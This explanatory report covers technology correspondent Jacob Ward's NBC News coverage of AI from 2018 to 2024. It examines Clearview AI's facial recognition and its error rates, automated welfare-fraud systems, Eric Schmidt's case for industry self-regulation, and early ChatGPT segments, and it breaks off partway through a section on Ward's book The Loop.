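# Jacob Ward's NBC News reporting on artificial intelligence

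## Who is Jacob Ward, and what did he do at NBC News?

Jacob Ward is a journalist who covers technology and how it affects the way people think and make decisions. He was the technology correspondent at NBC News from 2018 to 2024, reporting for its evening newscast, its morning show, the cable channel MSNBC and the streaming channel NBC News Now. When he started, most viewers used artificial intelligence (AI) without noticing it, through software that sorted their feeds or scored their loan applications. By the time he left, ChatGPT had been public for more than a year, and millions of people were knowingly using AI. Ward also wrote *The Loop* (2022), a book on AI and human decision-making.

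### Career up to NBC

Ward came to television from magazines. His last job in publishing was editor-in-chief of *Popular Science*, which he describes on his website as the world's largest science and technology publication at the time. In 2013 he joined the news network Al Jazeera as science and technology correspondent and stayed until 2018. He covered innovation, national security and geopolitics, and also reported on the heroin epidemic, environmental threats and gun violence. He says he found his on-screen manner there, a "high-energy, upbeat delivery of dark and difficult topics".

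NBC hired Ward in October 2018. Roush (2018) reported in *NBC News hires Ward to cover tech* that he would join the business and technology unit in December, based in San Francisco. He was to cover the technology industry, with an emphasis on technology's role in society. Ward says he reported on the unanticipated consequences of science and technology in people's lives.

Ward worked at NBC from 2018 to 2024, according to Omidyar Network (2025), a philanthropic organisation that later funded his reporting. Neither its announcement nor Ward's own career summaries give a reason for his departure.

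### The behavioural science behind the reporting

Two projects that began before Ward joined NBC News shaped how he approached AI. Both came out of behavioural science, the study of how people actually make decisions rather than how a perfectly rational person would.

The earlier of the two was *Hacking Your Mind*, a four-hour series for American public television that Ward co-wrote and hosted. Oregon Public Broadcasting produced it with a grant from the National Science Foundation, according to PBS Wisconsin's *Hacking Your Mind* (2020). Ward had been working on the series since 2016, so its broadcast date is a misleading guide to its influence. KPBS's *Hacking Your Mind* (2020) lists broadcasts from September 9 to 30, 2020, nearly two years after NBC hired him.

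The series draws mainly on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on fast and slow thinking. Fast thinking is automatic and effortless, as when adding two and two, while slow thinking is deliberate and tiring, as when multiplying 17 by 24 in your head. In the opening episode, PBS's *Living on Autopilot*, Ward calls the fast system an autopilot. It constantly produces decisions, which the slow system can override but often doesn't. Researchers at Caltech told him that when people choose between snacks, the brain registers taste about a fifth of a second before health, which is often long enough to settle the choice.

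Ward stages one of the classic experiments as a game show. He rigs a wheel to stop only at 10 or 65, has each contestant write down the number, and then asks what percentage of United Nations members are African countries. Contestants who see 65 tend to guess higher than those who see 10, although the wheel has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists call this anchoring. The evidence for it comes from the original experiments rather than from a handful of television contestants, but the scene is typical of how Ward explains things. He shows the mistake, names it, and then gives an example where it costs the viewer money, in this case the price on the windshield of a used car.

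The same episode covers bias between groups of people, which is close to his later subject. The psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt and her colleagues at Stanford used software to analyse the language in police body camera footage from Oakland, California. Across about 1,000 traffic stops, officers told white drivers the reason for the stop earlier and more consistently than they told black drivers. From an officer's words alone, the team could predict the driver's race about two-thirds of the time. Eberhardt told the police that none of this required a racist officer. "There are no evil people required," she told Ward. A reporter who accepts that idea can take seriously the possibility that a software product treats people unequally, even if nobody at the company intended it.

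Another researcher in the episode studies why one victim moves people more than many do. On the day newspapers printed the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian boy who drowned as his family fled the war, donations to the Red Cross rose to a hundred times the previous day's level. Years of published death tolls had not led to a comparable rise. The finding also applies to Ward's work, since television news commonly tells a large story through one person.

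The second episode, PBS's *Weapons of Influence*, is about the people who profit from these mistakes. The economist Richard Thaler explains to Ward that losing $100 feels about twice as bad as gaining $100 feels good, which makes it easy to sell shoppers insurance they do not need. Ward gives the example of a shop that offers a $35 protection plan on a piece of jewellery marked down to $35. The series applies the same reasoning to political campaigns and social media companies, which hold thousands of details about each person's behaviour.

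The other project was a 2018–19 fellowship at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), which brings together researchers from fields such as sociology, economics and psychology. Kahneman and Tversky are both past fellows. The Berggruen Institute, one of the centre's funding partners, paid for Ward's place and three others. The fellowship overlapped with his first months at NBC. The list of incoming fellows still gives his employer as Al Jazeera, because the centre published it before NBC hired him, but by March 2019, when he discussed techno-utopianism and Silicon Valley on CASBS's podcast *Human Centered* (2019), he was both a fellow and an NBC correspondent.

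He began writing *The Loop* there, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Jacob Ward*. The title is his name for a cycle in which systems learn people's habits, feed them back as choices, and so narrow what people do next. He had the idea well before ChatGPT. The Interval's *The Loop*, the programme note for a talk he gave in October 2019, describes a feedback cycle of pattern recognition that reduces human behaviour to something predictable.

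In an interview after he left NBC, Modern CTO's *How AI Will Dissolve Our Brains Just Like Google Maps*, Ward said that his thinking about AI rests entirely on behavioural science, and he called the PBS series a crash course in it. The dates support this link, though people often make their careers sound more orderly in retrospect. His favourite illustration is that people who let a phone choose every turn lose their sense of direction, and he expects something similar to happen to judgement when software makes the choices. He offers this as an analogy and cites no study. His training was in human weaknesses rather than computer science, which predisposes a reporter to ask what a system does to people before asking how it works.

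### Four outlets and their audiences

At NBC, Ward had to fit that kind of explanation into programmes with very different formats. The tightest for time was *NBC Nightly News*, the network's flagship evening newscast. Janelle Rodriguez, the NBC News executive then in charge of *Nightly News* and the streaming channel, said in a conference talk, ISOJ's *The Future of News is NOW* (2023), that the newscast had 22 minutes of content a night. If ten stories share those minutes, each averages little more than two. That is enough time for a correspondent to introduce one affected person, put a criticism to a company, and report its answer, but hardly enough to explain how a system learned what it learned, or how often it errs and for whom.

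In return, the programme offers a large audience. In the week of October 30, 2023, it averaged 6.766 million viewers, according to NBCUniversal News Group's *NBC Nightly News with Lester Holt Delivers Largest Total Viewer Audience* (2023). That was its best week since March of that year, so an ordinary night drew fewer. Only about 15 percent of those viewers were between 25 and 54, which fits Rodriguez's description of the audience as broad but much older than the one for NBC's social media news. An explanation of AI on *Nightly News* therefore had to make sense to people who might never have used the product being explained.

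*TODAY*, the morning show, runs for hours and has a looser format. A correspondent can play a short taped report and then take questions from the hosts, who ask roughly what a viewer might ask. That suits practical matters, such as which setting to change or which scam to watch for, better than disputes over evidence. On MSNBC, the usual form was a live conversation with an anchor, often tied to the day's political news. An anchor can ask follow-up questions and draw out qualifications, but the reporter has less chance to show documents or demonstrate a product. MSNBC and NBC News belonged to the same organisation throughout Ward's time. MSNBC's owner has since moved it into a new company, Versant, and Poynter reported during the split that the channel and NBC News were no longer associated.

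NBC News Now, the free streaming channel, was about four years old when Rodriguez spoke in 2023. She said streaming let correspondents experiment with the length and form of their stories. The audience surprised her. About 90 percent of viewing was on television sets, and alongside younger viewers the channel had a large group over 60 who had given up cable to save money. A longer report on the channel could therefore reach some of the same kind of people who watched the evening news.

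The outlets also shared reporting. Rodriguez recalled that a decade earlier, correspondents at most networks worked for either the morning or the evening show, and a story that missed the evening broadcast tended to disappear. By 2023, the same day's reporting could go to several outlets, so a single clip may be incomplete evidence of what Ward told the public. A qualification missing from a two-minute *Nightly News* segment may have appeared in a longer version elsewhere, but the short version had the mass audience.

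### Terms

A few technical terms recur throughout Ward's reporting, and television segments often use them loosely.

In **machine learning**, software finds patterns in data, so programmers don't have to write every rule by hand. For example, a spam filter can learn from thousands of emails that people have marked as junk.

**Facial recognition** software turns a face in an image into numbers and compares them with stored faces to find or confirm an identity. It can confirm who someone is to unlock a phone, or search a police database to try to identify a stranger. An error in a police search can link an innocent person to a crime.

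**An automated decision system** scores, ranks or sorts people for decisions such as who gets a loan, a job or a welfare benefit. Some systems make the decision outright, and others produce a score for an official, who may or may not question it.

**Algorithmic bias** is a systematic difference in how a system treats or misjudges groups of people, often inherited from its data. Software that learns from a company's past hiring decisions can reproduce the preferences of the managers who made them, even if its programmers never intended it to.

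**Generative AI** refers to models that produce text, images, sound or video on request, such as the one behind ChatGPT. In her 2023 talk, Rodriguez said the early ChatGPT worked like autocorrect, filling in the words that sounded most plausible without checking facts. In one case she cited, it falsely listed a law professor as having been accused of sexual assault and supported this with a nonexistent *Washington Post* article. Later versions can search the web and point to real pages, but they still sometimes make things up.

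### After NBC

Since leaving the network, Ward has worked mainly under his own name. The year before he joined CNN, he founded *The Rip Current*, a newsletter and podcast on technology companies, business and politics, according to Barrett Media's *CNN Adds Jacob Ward as Contributor*. In the summer of 2025 he wrote there about the surveillance contractor Palantir, cryptocurrency and OpenAI's GPT-5 model. He also interviewed Aza Raskin, a co-creator of the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, about the catastrophic risks of AI. The interview lasted more than an hour, over three times as long as the content of a *Nightly News* edition.

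In July 2025 Omidyar Network made Ward one of six reporters in residence for six months. The programme pays a monthly stipend and travel costs, and the reporters keep full editorial control. Ward used the residency to investigate the unforeseen effects of inventions and to write about what he calls a philosophy of restraint. He was advising companies on how to deploy AI in the same period, according to the biography accompanying Urgent Futures' *How AI Futures, Authoritarianism, & Behavioral Science Fit Together*. He made his statements from these years as a commentator and consultant, and they are weaker evidence of what he told NBC's viewers than the broadcasts are.

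Ward returned to network news in 2026. On June 3, CNN (2026) announced that he had joined as an on-air contributor and described *The Rip Current* as an independent investigative outlet covering large technology companies, AI accountability and corporate power.

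## How did Ward report on facial recognition?

In late April 2020, NBC News reported that the facial recognition company Clearview AI wanted to help trace people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Independent records link this story to Ward more firmly than any of his other facial recognition stories. The campaign group Privacy International credits NBC's written version to Ward and Chiara Sottile in *Clearview AI offers to help US federal and state agencies*. A US senator wrote to Clearview that week after the story ran, and the company's lawyer replied, so readers can compare what Clearview told NBC with what it told Congress.

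### How Clearview's search works

Clearview had become widely known that January, when the *New York Times* revealed that hundreds of law enforcement officials had been using its database. The company built the database by scraping photos (copying them automatically with software) from social media and other public sites, without asking the people in them. By Clearview's own count, the database held about 2.8 billion faces in October 2019 and more than three billion photos by the following spring.

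Facial recognition software converts a photo of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding, designed so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) used a common version of this method in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. They ran mugshots through a trained model called ArcFace and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. If each embedding is pictured as an arrow, the score is 1 when two arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

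Clearview uses its own software, but a search follows the same pattern. An officer uploads a photo and, if it contains several people, chooses a face. The software compares that face with the stored ones and returns the matching photos, each with a link to the page it came from. The links provide much of the product's value because a social media page often shows a person's name, employer and friends.

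A search finds the stored faces that look most like the person's, and a cutoff score determines whether the officer sees them. The search cannot establish that the person is in the database.

### What the company told NBC

Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told NBC that the company was in talks with "federal and state" authorities about contact tracing, according to BuzzFeed News' *A US Senator Wants To Know Which Federal Authorities Are Using Clearview*. Contact tracing means finding and warning the people an infected person has met. Privacy International's summary of the NBC story mentions federal agencies and three state agencies. The plan relied on cameras that shops and restaurants already had. Tracers would have needed a picture of the patient to find that face in stored footage. They would then have picked out the people nearby and searched Clearview's database to identify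 them.

BuzzFeed News noted that it was unclear how Clearview would get pictures of patients or follow their movements on a large scale. A face match also doesn't measure how close two people stood or for how long, and by then many shoppers were wearing masks.

A reporter who repeats a claim like Ton-That's can end up giving the company free advertising, because a young company benefits when people believe that governments want its product. But the claim was also plausible. BuzzFeed News had seen internal documents listing about 2,900 institutions that had run Clearview searches, mostly on free trials, and some police departments had not known that their own employees were using it. Judging by the web address that Privacy International recorded, the headline on Ward and Sottile's article mentioned both the company's offer and a senator's questions. Other outlets repeated Ton-That's answers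 but not the questions NBC asked, so their reports don't show how hard NBC pressed him. He named no agency, even when BuzzFeed News asked him directly.

### The senator's letter and the reply

The senator was Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who had already written to Clearview twice that year. Nextgov's *Senator Wants Details on Clearview AI's Contact Tracing Pitches* connected his April 30 letter with NBC's report, which it dated to that Monday. NBC deserves only part of the credit for the letter. It got the chief executive on record, but Markey (2020) cited a March 17 *Wall Street Journal* article for the contact tracing plans.

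Markey asked Clearview to name every government body it had dealt with over the pandemic, describe any agreements, and give its evidence that face matching would help. He asked whether it was marketing real-time recognition. He also asked for the qualifications of a panel that had vouched for the product's accuracy, and whether Clearview would let experts test the product for false matches and for errors on people of colour, then publish the results.

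Ekeland (2020), Clearview's lawyer, replied on May 15. He described the talks with federal and state authorities as "confidential discussions with a small number of public officials", without naming any agency or saying whether the officials were federal or state. He wrote that the purpose was to explore how Clearview might help.

Both statements can be true, since a few exploratory phone calls would be enough for either. But the company claims much less in the written one. Someone who heard only the NBC version could reasonably have thought agencies were preparing to adopt the system.

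Ekeland was firmer about surveillance, writing that Clearview sold only after-the-fact searches, not real-time ones. His statement is compatible with the contact tracing plan, because tracers could have searched recorded footage. He offered no evidence that the method would work and did not answer the question about expert testing.

Markey did get a clear answer on deletion. In March, Ekeland had told him that people needed a government ID for "access or removal". In May, Ekeland wrote that only access requests required one, and that Clearview had processed thousands of deletion requests that year without ID.

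### Is there privacy in a public place?

Ton-That also argued that the plan would not invade anyone's privacy, because people in a shop or a gym have no reasonable expectation of privacy and everyone would want to know if they had been near an infected person. He had defended the database in a similar way that February. The Next Web's *Facial recognition company CEO says he doesn’t need permission* (2020) reports that he told CBS the First Amendment gave him a right to collect photos that were already public.

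Selinger and Hartzog answered him in *Don't use face recognition to fight COVID*, an essay that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society posted on its site. They agreed that people can expect less privacy once they leave home, and that a photographer may take their picture, but denied that people therefore give up all their privacy. They argued that this idea dates from a time when surveillance was primitive, and that applying it now could let governments and companies monitor everyone, everywhere they go in public, for life.

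The disagreement is about whether being seen is the same as being identified. A shopper accepts that strangers will notice them, partly because those strangers don't know their name and will soon forget their face. A searchable recording removes both protections. Ton-That's point that people want to know about their exposure is stronger, but it supports warning them, which does not require a company to identify everyone in the shop. Apple and Google were already working on a more privacy-focused system for phone apps.

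### What an accuracy test would have to show

Ekeland's reply included the accuracy report that Markey had questioned. In October 2019 a three-person panel ran photos of 834 federal and state legislators through Clearview and checked the top two results for each. They found no errors and rated the system 100 percent accurate across all demographic groups. The panellists, whose biographies don't mention facial recognition, were a former chief judge of New York, an AI entrepreneur who had worked on language and robotics, and an urban policy writer with a background in technology consulting.

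The panel said it had followed a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in 25,000 arrest photos. The ACLU rejected the comparison. Any match in its test was a mistake because the photos were of other people, whereas Clearview's panel searched for politicians in a database full of their pictures, so a correct answer was almost always available. Markey pointed out that the panel had apparently not considered what happens when police search for someone who isn't in the database.

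That is where false positives become dangerous. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, while a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. If the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability *p* per comparison, and the comparisons are independent, a search through *N* strangers produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

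*FRTE Demographics*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, compares algorithms at a cutoff where the overall false match rate, *p*, is 0.00003. At that rate, a search of 1,000 faces would produce a false match about 3 percent of the time, and a search of 100,000 faces about 95 percent. If the rate for one group were ten times higher, the figure for 1,000 faces would rise to 26 percent. To keep the risk at 1 percent in a search of three billion faces, *p* would have to be about one in 300 billion. NIST cautions that some systems don't search this way, so testers have to measure the real rate. Clearview's report gave only a fixed "confidence level" of 99.6 percent, which is not an error rate.

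Differences that large between groups are realistic. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images. When the software compared two photos, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In searches of an FBI mugshot database, Black women had higher rates of false positives, but some algorithms showed no such gap, and the fairest were also among the most accurate.

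The false positives occur even with excellent pictures. One possible cause is training data with too few faces from a group, which can make the software give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from that group. Poor lighting and camera angles mainly cause false negatives.

NIST did not use scraped or surveillance images in the 2019 study, so the results do not show how a product like Clearview performs on a blurry frame from a shop camera. Accuracy is much lower and the effect of bias is greater in such settings, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

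A British test shows how much the panel's method could miss. The National Physical Laboratory examined the algorithm that UK police use to search about 19 million custody photos. The UK government's *Summary* (2025) of the results reports that when the right person was among them, the software found a match in over 99 percent of searches, which is close to perfect by the standard Clearview's panel used. But at a lower setting, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The rate for Black women was 9.9 percent.

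The cutoff is also a policy choice. Police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The UK government has since bought a new algorithm, which it says can run without significant differences between groups.

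Police usually answer that a person checks every match. But the best wrong match in a huge database is a lookalike by design, and people find lookalikes persuasive. Argueta and colleagues tested this with photo lineups, the six pictures that American police show to witnesses. They searched collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots for the innocent man who most resembled the target, then placed him among five other innocent people. When he came from a larger collection, participants were more likely to pick him and more confident in their choice. The experiment used only eight target identities, all African American men, and its participants were not real crime victims. Even so, its largest collection was tiny compared with Clearview's.

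### Clearview and American policing since 2020

Clearview has kept its main business despite its legal troubles. A 2022 settlement with the ACLU ended sales of its database to private organisations, but Ton-That said in The Record's *Clearview AI CEO* that the settlement changed nothing "on a material level". In March 2025 a federal judge approved a class settlement that gave people whose faces Clearview had used a 23 percent stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025). This means they gain if the company grows. State attorneys general from both parties objected to the settlement.

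Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. In October 2025, a tribunal ruled that the company's work was related to monitoring people's behaviour and fell under UK data protection law, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview has permission to appeal. In October 2026, it still denied that it monitors behaviour and argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026).

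Clearview's business with the American government has meanwhile grown. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $9.2 million contract with the company in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. In February 2026, Customs and Border Protection ordered 15 licences for $225,000, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. By then Clearview was advertising more than 60 billion images, about twenty times what it claimed when Ton-That spoke to NBC.

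Clearview is also testing a tool that looks for a person's possible addresses, employers and associates, according to Lacsina in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. In March 2020, Ekeland had assured Markey that the company did not match names or addresses with photos.

Immigration agents now also scan faces in the street. They use a separate app, Mobile Fortify, which searches government databases and returns biographical details and any removal order. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the app has made mistakes and that agents have used it on American citizens. ICE plans to give a similar app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, an opinion piece that draws on a submission by migrant rights advocates to the United Nations, Gurmu, Opoti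 and Mohamed (2026) wrote that agents scanned people before knowing whether they were citizens during a large immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026.

The clearest harm so far from local police using facial recognition is wrongful arrest. Argueta and colleagues name nine people whom police arrested after a facial recognition search and a witness's mistaken identification. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, though the victim did not describe the culprit as pregnant. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from putting someone in a lineup based only on a facial recognition match, but there is no equivalent federal law.

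## What did Ward tell viewers about automated decisions and generative AI?

Ward's best-documented report from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is "The Power of A.I.", an episode of *Meet the Press Reports* that NBC broadcast in May 2023. Written records confirm two of his interviewees. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents poor clients, talked about software that helps decide who gets public benefits. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued that AI companies should set their own limits. Ward stayed at NBC into 2024, but there are few written records of his later segments on generative AI, so much of what follows depends on this one episode.

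### "The Power of A.I."

When NBC News (2023) announced the sixth season of the series on May 5, it named Ward as the correspondent for an episode on rapid advances in AI and "the dangers it might pose". Episodes streamed on NBC News Now on Fridays at 10:30 p.m. and aired again on Sundays after *Meet the Press*, the network's political interview programme. Peacock's *Meet the Press Reports* lists the AI episode as the second of the season, and Gilman dates her interview to Sunday, May 14. If the series ran weekly, the episode first streamed on Friday, May 12.

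The format gave Ward more time than the evening newscast did. Each episode had a long report from one correspondent, followed by interviews and a panel discussion with Chuck Todd, the moderator of *Meet the Press*. But the report, interviews and panel together ran for only 27 minutes.

Gilman directs a clinic at the University of Baltimore where law students handle cases for people on low incomes, including disputes over benefits. She told Ward about representing clients affected by algorithmic systems, a more immediate subject than the questions about "the future of humanity" mentioned in Peacock's one-line description. Less than six months after ChatGPT appeared, Ward was giving airtime to a kind of software that had been causing problems for years and did not involve chatbots.

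### How a benefit decision goes wrong

A person can lose benefits because of an automated decision system without knowing it exists. In Arkansas, several disabled and elderly people lost some of their care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, found out only later that an algorithm had set how much care they would get, according to NPR's *TechTonic Justice's Kevin De Liban discusses how AI can cause problems* (2025).

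Suppose a woman works in a warehouse in January and February, earns $1,800 each month, and has no work in March. She reports all of this correctly to the agency that pays her food benefits. Her employer reports wages by the quarter, so the government's wage database contains a single figure, $3,600. The agency's software divides it by three and assigns $1,200 to March, even though she reported no wages for that month.

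The software then scores her case for fraud. The income mismatch adds 45 points, and a recent change of address and a missed appointment add 15 each. Her total is 75, and the agency stops payments to anyone above 70. She would have stayed under the cutoff without the missed appointment, but the database has no field for the reason she missed it.

That detail resembles a real case. In the fall of 2008, Omega Young of Indiana had to renew her Medicaid but couldn't make the appointment because she had ovarian cancer. She called her local office to say she was in the hospital, but the state cut off her benefits for "failure to cooperate", as NPR's *'Automating Inequality'* (2018) recounts. She also lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments, and could no longer afford her medication or rent.

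The woman in the example now gets a letter that gives unreported income as the reason and doesn't mention software, so she assumes a caseworker looked at her file. She can appeal, and if she finds her payslips in time she may well win. But she doesn't know about the division by three or the points for changing address, so she can't object to them, and the next person with irregular work will get the same letter.

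If someone wrongly flagged for fraud doesn't appeal, perhaps because she thinks she made an error on a form, the agency may record the case as confirmed fraud. A machine learning system trained on old cases would then treat its own mistake as a correct answer.

Agency staff may not be able to explain the score either. In *Public Benefits, Private Vendors*, Fergusson (2023) reported that private companies had developed most of the benefit systems uncovered by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. Finding out where states use such systems also takes work. Through its *Benefits Decoded* project, Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign set out to build a national database of them using public records requests.

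The Brown researchers are also studying what the Constitution requires of states that adopt these algorithms. The relevant principle is procedural due process, which broadly means that the government must give people notice and a fair chance to respond before it takes something from them. A letter that doesn't mention the software technically gives notice, but the recipient can't respond to the software's mistake.

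De Liban's clients won in court, and he told NPR that the Arkansas legislature also turned against the system after disabled people and their families campaigned. But his clients had a lawyer who worked out what had happened, and many people who lose benefits never get one.

### Why most fraud accusations can be false

Gilman had been arguing against these systems well before she met Ward. In *How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor*, Gilman (2020) wrote that there was very little evidence for President Trump's suggestion of "tremendous fraud" in welfare programmes. The rarer fraud is, the larger the share of a system's accusations that will be false.

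Let *r* be the share of recipients who commit fraud, *s* the share of those people the software flags, and *f* the share of honest recipients it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged people who are innocent is then

(1 − *r*)*f* / [(1 − *r*)*f* + *rs*].

If 1 percent of an agency's 100,000 recipients commit fraud, software that catches 90 percent of them will correctly flag 900 people. If it also wrongly flags 12 percent of the 99,000 honest recipients, that adds 11,880 people, so about 93 percent of those flagged have done nothing wrong. Cutting the error rate for honest recipients to 1 percent would reduce the number wrongly flagged to 990, but they would still be more than half of the people accused.

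These numbers are hypothetical, but the result matches one from Michigan. The state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 cases that a fraud detection system had marked as fraudulent and found that 93 percent did not involve fraud, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). That is the right figure for deciding whether to trust an accusation, but we can't tell from it alone whether rare fraud, bad data or a badly written rule was mostly to blame. It also leaves out any fraud the system missed.

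Michigan has since begun using AI in decisions about SNAP, the federal food benefit often called food stamps. Gilman asked how well the state had tested the new tool, and said untested systems turn recipients into "guinea pigs".

De Liban told NPR that every government use of AI he had seen had likely harmed the public. That is a sweeping claim, and lawyers who fight these systems mainly see the failures, because people whose benefits arrive on time don't go to a legal clinic. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so a fair test would compare their error rate with the software's on the same files.

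But software can repeat one mistake across thousands of files before anyone notices. Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that fraud detection algorithms around the world have led agencies to wrongly accuse thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their jobs. A small improvement in average accuracy would do little to make up for that harm if the people accused had no practical way to get an error corrected.

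### Should AI companies write their own rules?

Schmidt's interview was about who should control the technology. The programme promoted it on May 14 as part of *Meet the Press Reports*, in a post that Futurism reproduced. Schmidt told Ward that the problems would get much worse as AI became more widely available, but he wanted the existing companies to define "reasonable boundaries". He argued that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible", as Al-Sibai quotes him in *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*.

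Schmidt did support some limits. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that he thought early government rules always come out too restrictive, and that he preferred an agreement among the leading companies not to engage in a "race to the bottom". He also wanted international agreement on how to prevent the worst behaviour.

Al-Sibai pointed to the obvious conflict of interest. Companies that write their own rules can choose lenient ones. They would also have to keep any agreement despite the competition it is meant to restrain, and Schmidt's quoted remarks don't explain who would enforce it. As with the Clearview story, other outlets repeated the answers but left out most of the questions, so it is hard to tell how far Ward pressed Schmidt on this.

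Schmidt's claim about expertise was partly right. In 2023 few officials could have judged what the next generation of models would be able to do. But many useful rules don't depend on that kind of knowledge. Michigan's auditor, for example, could find out how often a fraud detection system was wrong without knowing how to build one.

A later case, which did not come from Ward's reporting, illustrates the same point about generative AI and similar products. In September 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its AI lawyer performed at the level of a human one. The FTC also alleged that the company had not hired or retained lawyers to check the quality of the legal features.

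DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC commissioners voted 5–0 to approve the final order on January 16, 2025, and the agency announced it in February. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

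The regulator could bring that case by asking what the company had promised and whether it had checked. This approach is easy to apply to advertising because the company has already put its claim in writing. Anticipating dangers that nobody has seen yet is harder, and Schmidt's objection has more force there.

Gilman's clients and Schmidt also have different interests over whether AI systems should have to explain their outputs. At a congressional hearing in early May 2023, Schmidt dismissed a European rule that systems used for something critical must be able to do this. He said that today's systems can't "by definition". That is a fair technical objection to demanding a full account of how a large model reached an answer, but it is also an argument for using something simpler to decide benefits. An agency could use a short list of published rules, so that a recipient could see which one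 had counted against her.

Ward's exchange with Schmidt seems to have aired again on June 11, 2023, in a special edition of *Meet the Press*. The summary of Meet the Press' *The A.I. Revolution* (2023) lists an item in which Ward asks Google's former chief executive whether anyone can regulate the people who build AI. The other items were about a "HAL moment" (a reference to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*), digital versions of actors, and synthetic media. The summary doesn't mention benefits or Gilman, so viewers who watched only the main programme may have seen the debate about regulation but not the people whom automated decisions had already hurt.

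### ChatGPT on *Nightly News*

*NBC Nightly News* had covered ChatGPT at least twice before Ward's episode. Accounts of the two segments don't name the correspondent, so there is no good basis for crediting them to Ward. The segments show what NBC's largest news audience was hearing about generative AI in its first months.

The earlier segment was *New AI technology ChatGPT raising questions about human creativity* (December 22, 2022). The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI's effects on the public, lists it among its press coverage, but the listing doesn't name any interviewees or give details of the argument.

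The January 24, 2023, segment on exams and cheating is better documented. ChatGPT had earned a B or B− on a graduate exam at the Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, and averaged a C+ on law exams at the University of Minnesota, according to a summary from NYU. The law school result came from a paper by four Minnesota professors, and the segment also discussed how such models might affect higher education, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *NBC Nightly News Quotes Paper by Profs. Choi, Hickman, Monahan and Schwarcz* (2023).

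Exam grades work well on television because every viewer understands a C+, but they are less useful for measuring what a chatbot can do. Examiners ask law students about contracts because a student who writes a passable answer can probably also spot a problem in a real contract. In 2023 nobody could assume the same of ChatGPT, which might write a good paragraph and then invent a case to support it.

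In the same segment, Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, said universities could either detect the cheating or design writing assignments with ChatGPT in mind. Detection has the same weakness as fraud scoring. Suppose students used a chatbot to write 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 90 of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would accuse 135 students, 45 of them innocent. Redesigning assignments takes more of a teacher's time, but it doesn't require students to prove they wrote their own essays.

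## Which AI risks did Ward put first, and how well does that emphasis hold up?

At NBC, Ward worried most that people would gradually let companies' software make their choices for them. He said much less about AI escaping human control, which he called "a theoretical outcome down the road" on *TODAY* in 2023. Later research supports his suspicion of company incentives better than his view that people are easily steered, and AI systems have since misbehaved in ways his argument doesn't cover.

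### The loop, step by step

*The Loop* starts from the fast, automatic thinking that Ward had explained on public television. People make most decisions by instinct, and machine learning systems find patterns in those decisions. Companies use the patterns to offer people whatever they are most likely to accept. Each acceptance becomes new data, and the range of things people choose shrinks.

In his October 2019 talk, Ward applied this to culture and family life. According to The Interval, he asked whether people who let AI write their favourite music would lose the ability to write it themselves. He also asked whether audiences would end up watching the same thing over and over if the only screenplays approved were those that AI matched to past hits.

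His most detailed example comes from an excerpt from the book, *What's it like when an algorithm moderates your divorce* (2022), in which Ward meets Yacqueline, a mother in Northern California. She and her son's father could not settle even small arrangements without verbal abuse, so a judge ordered them to communicate only through an app called coParenter.

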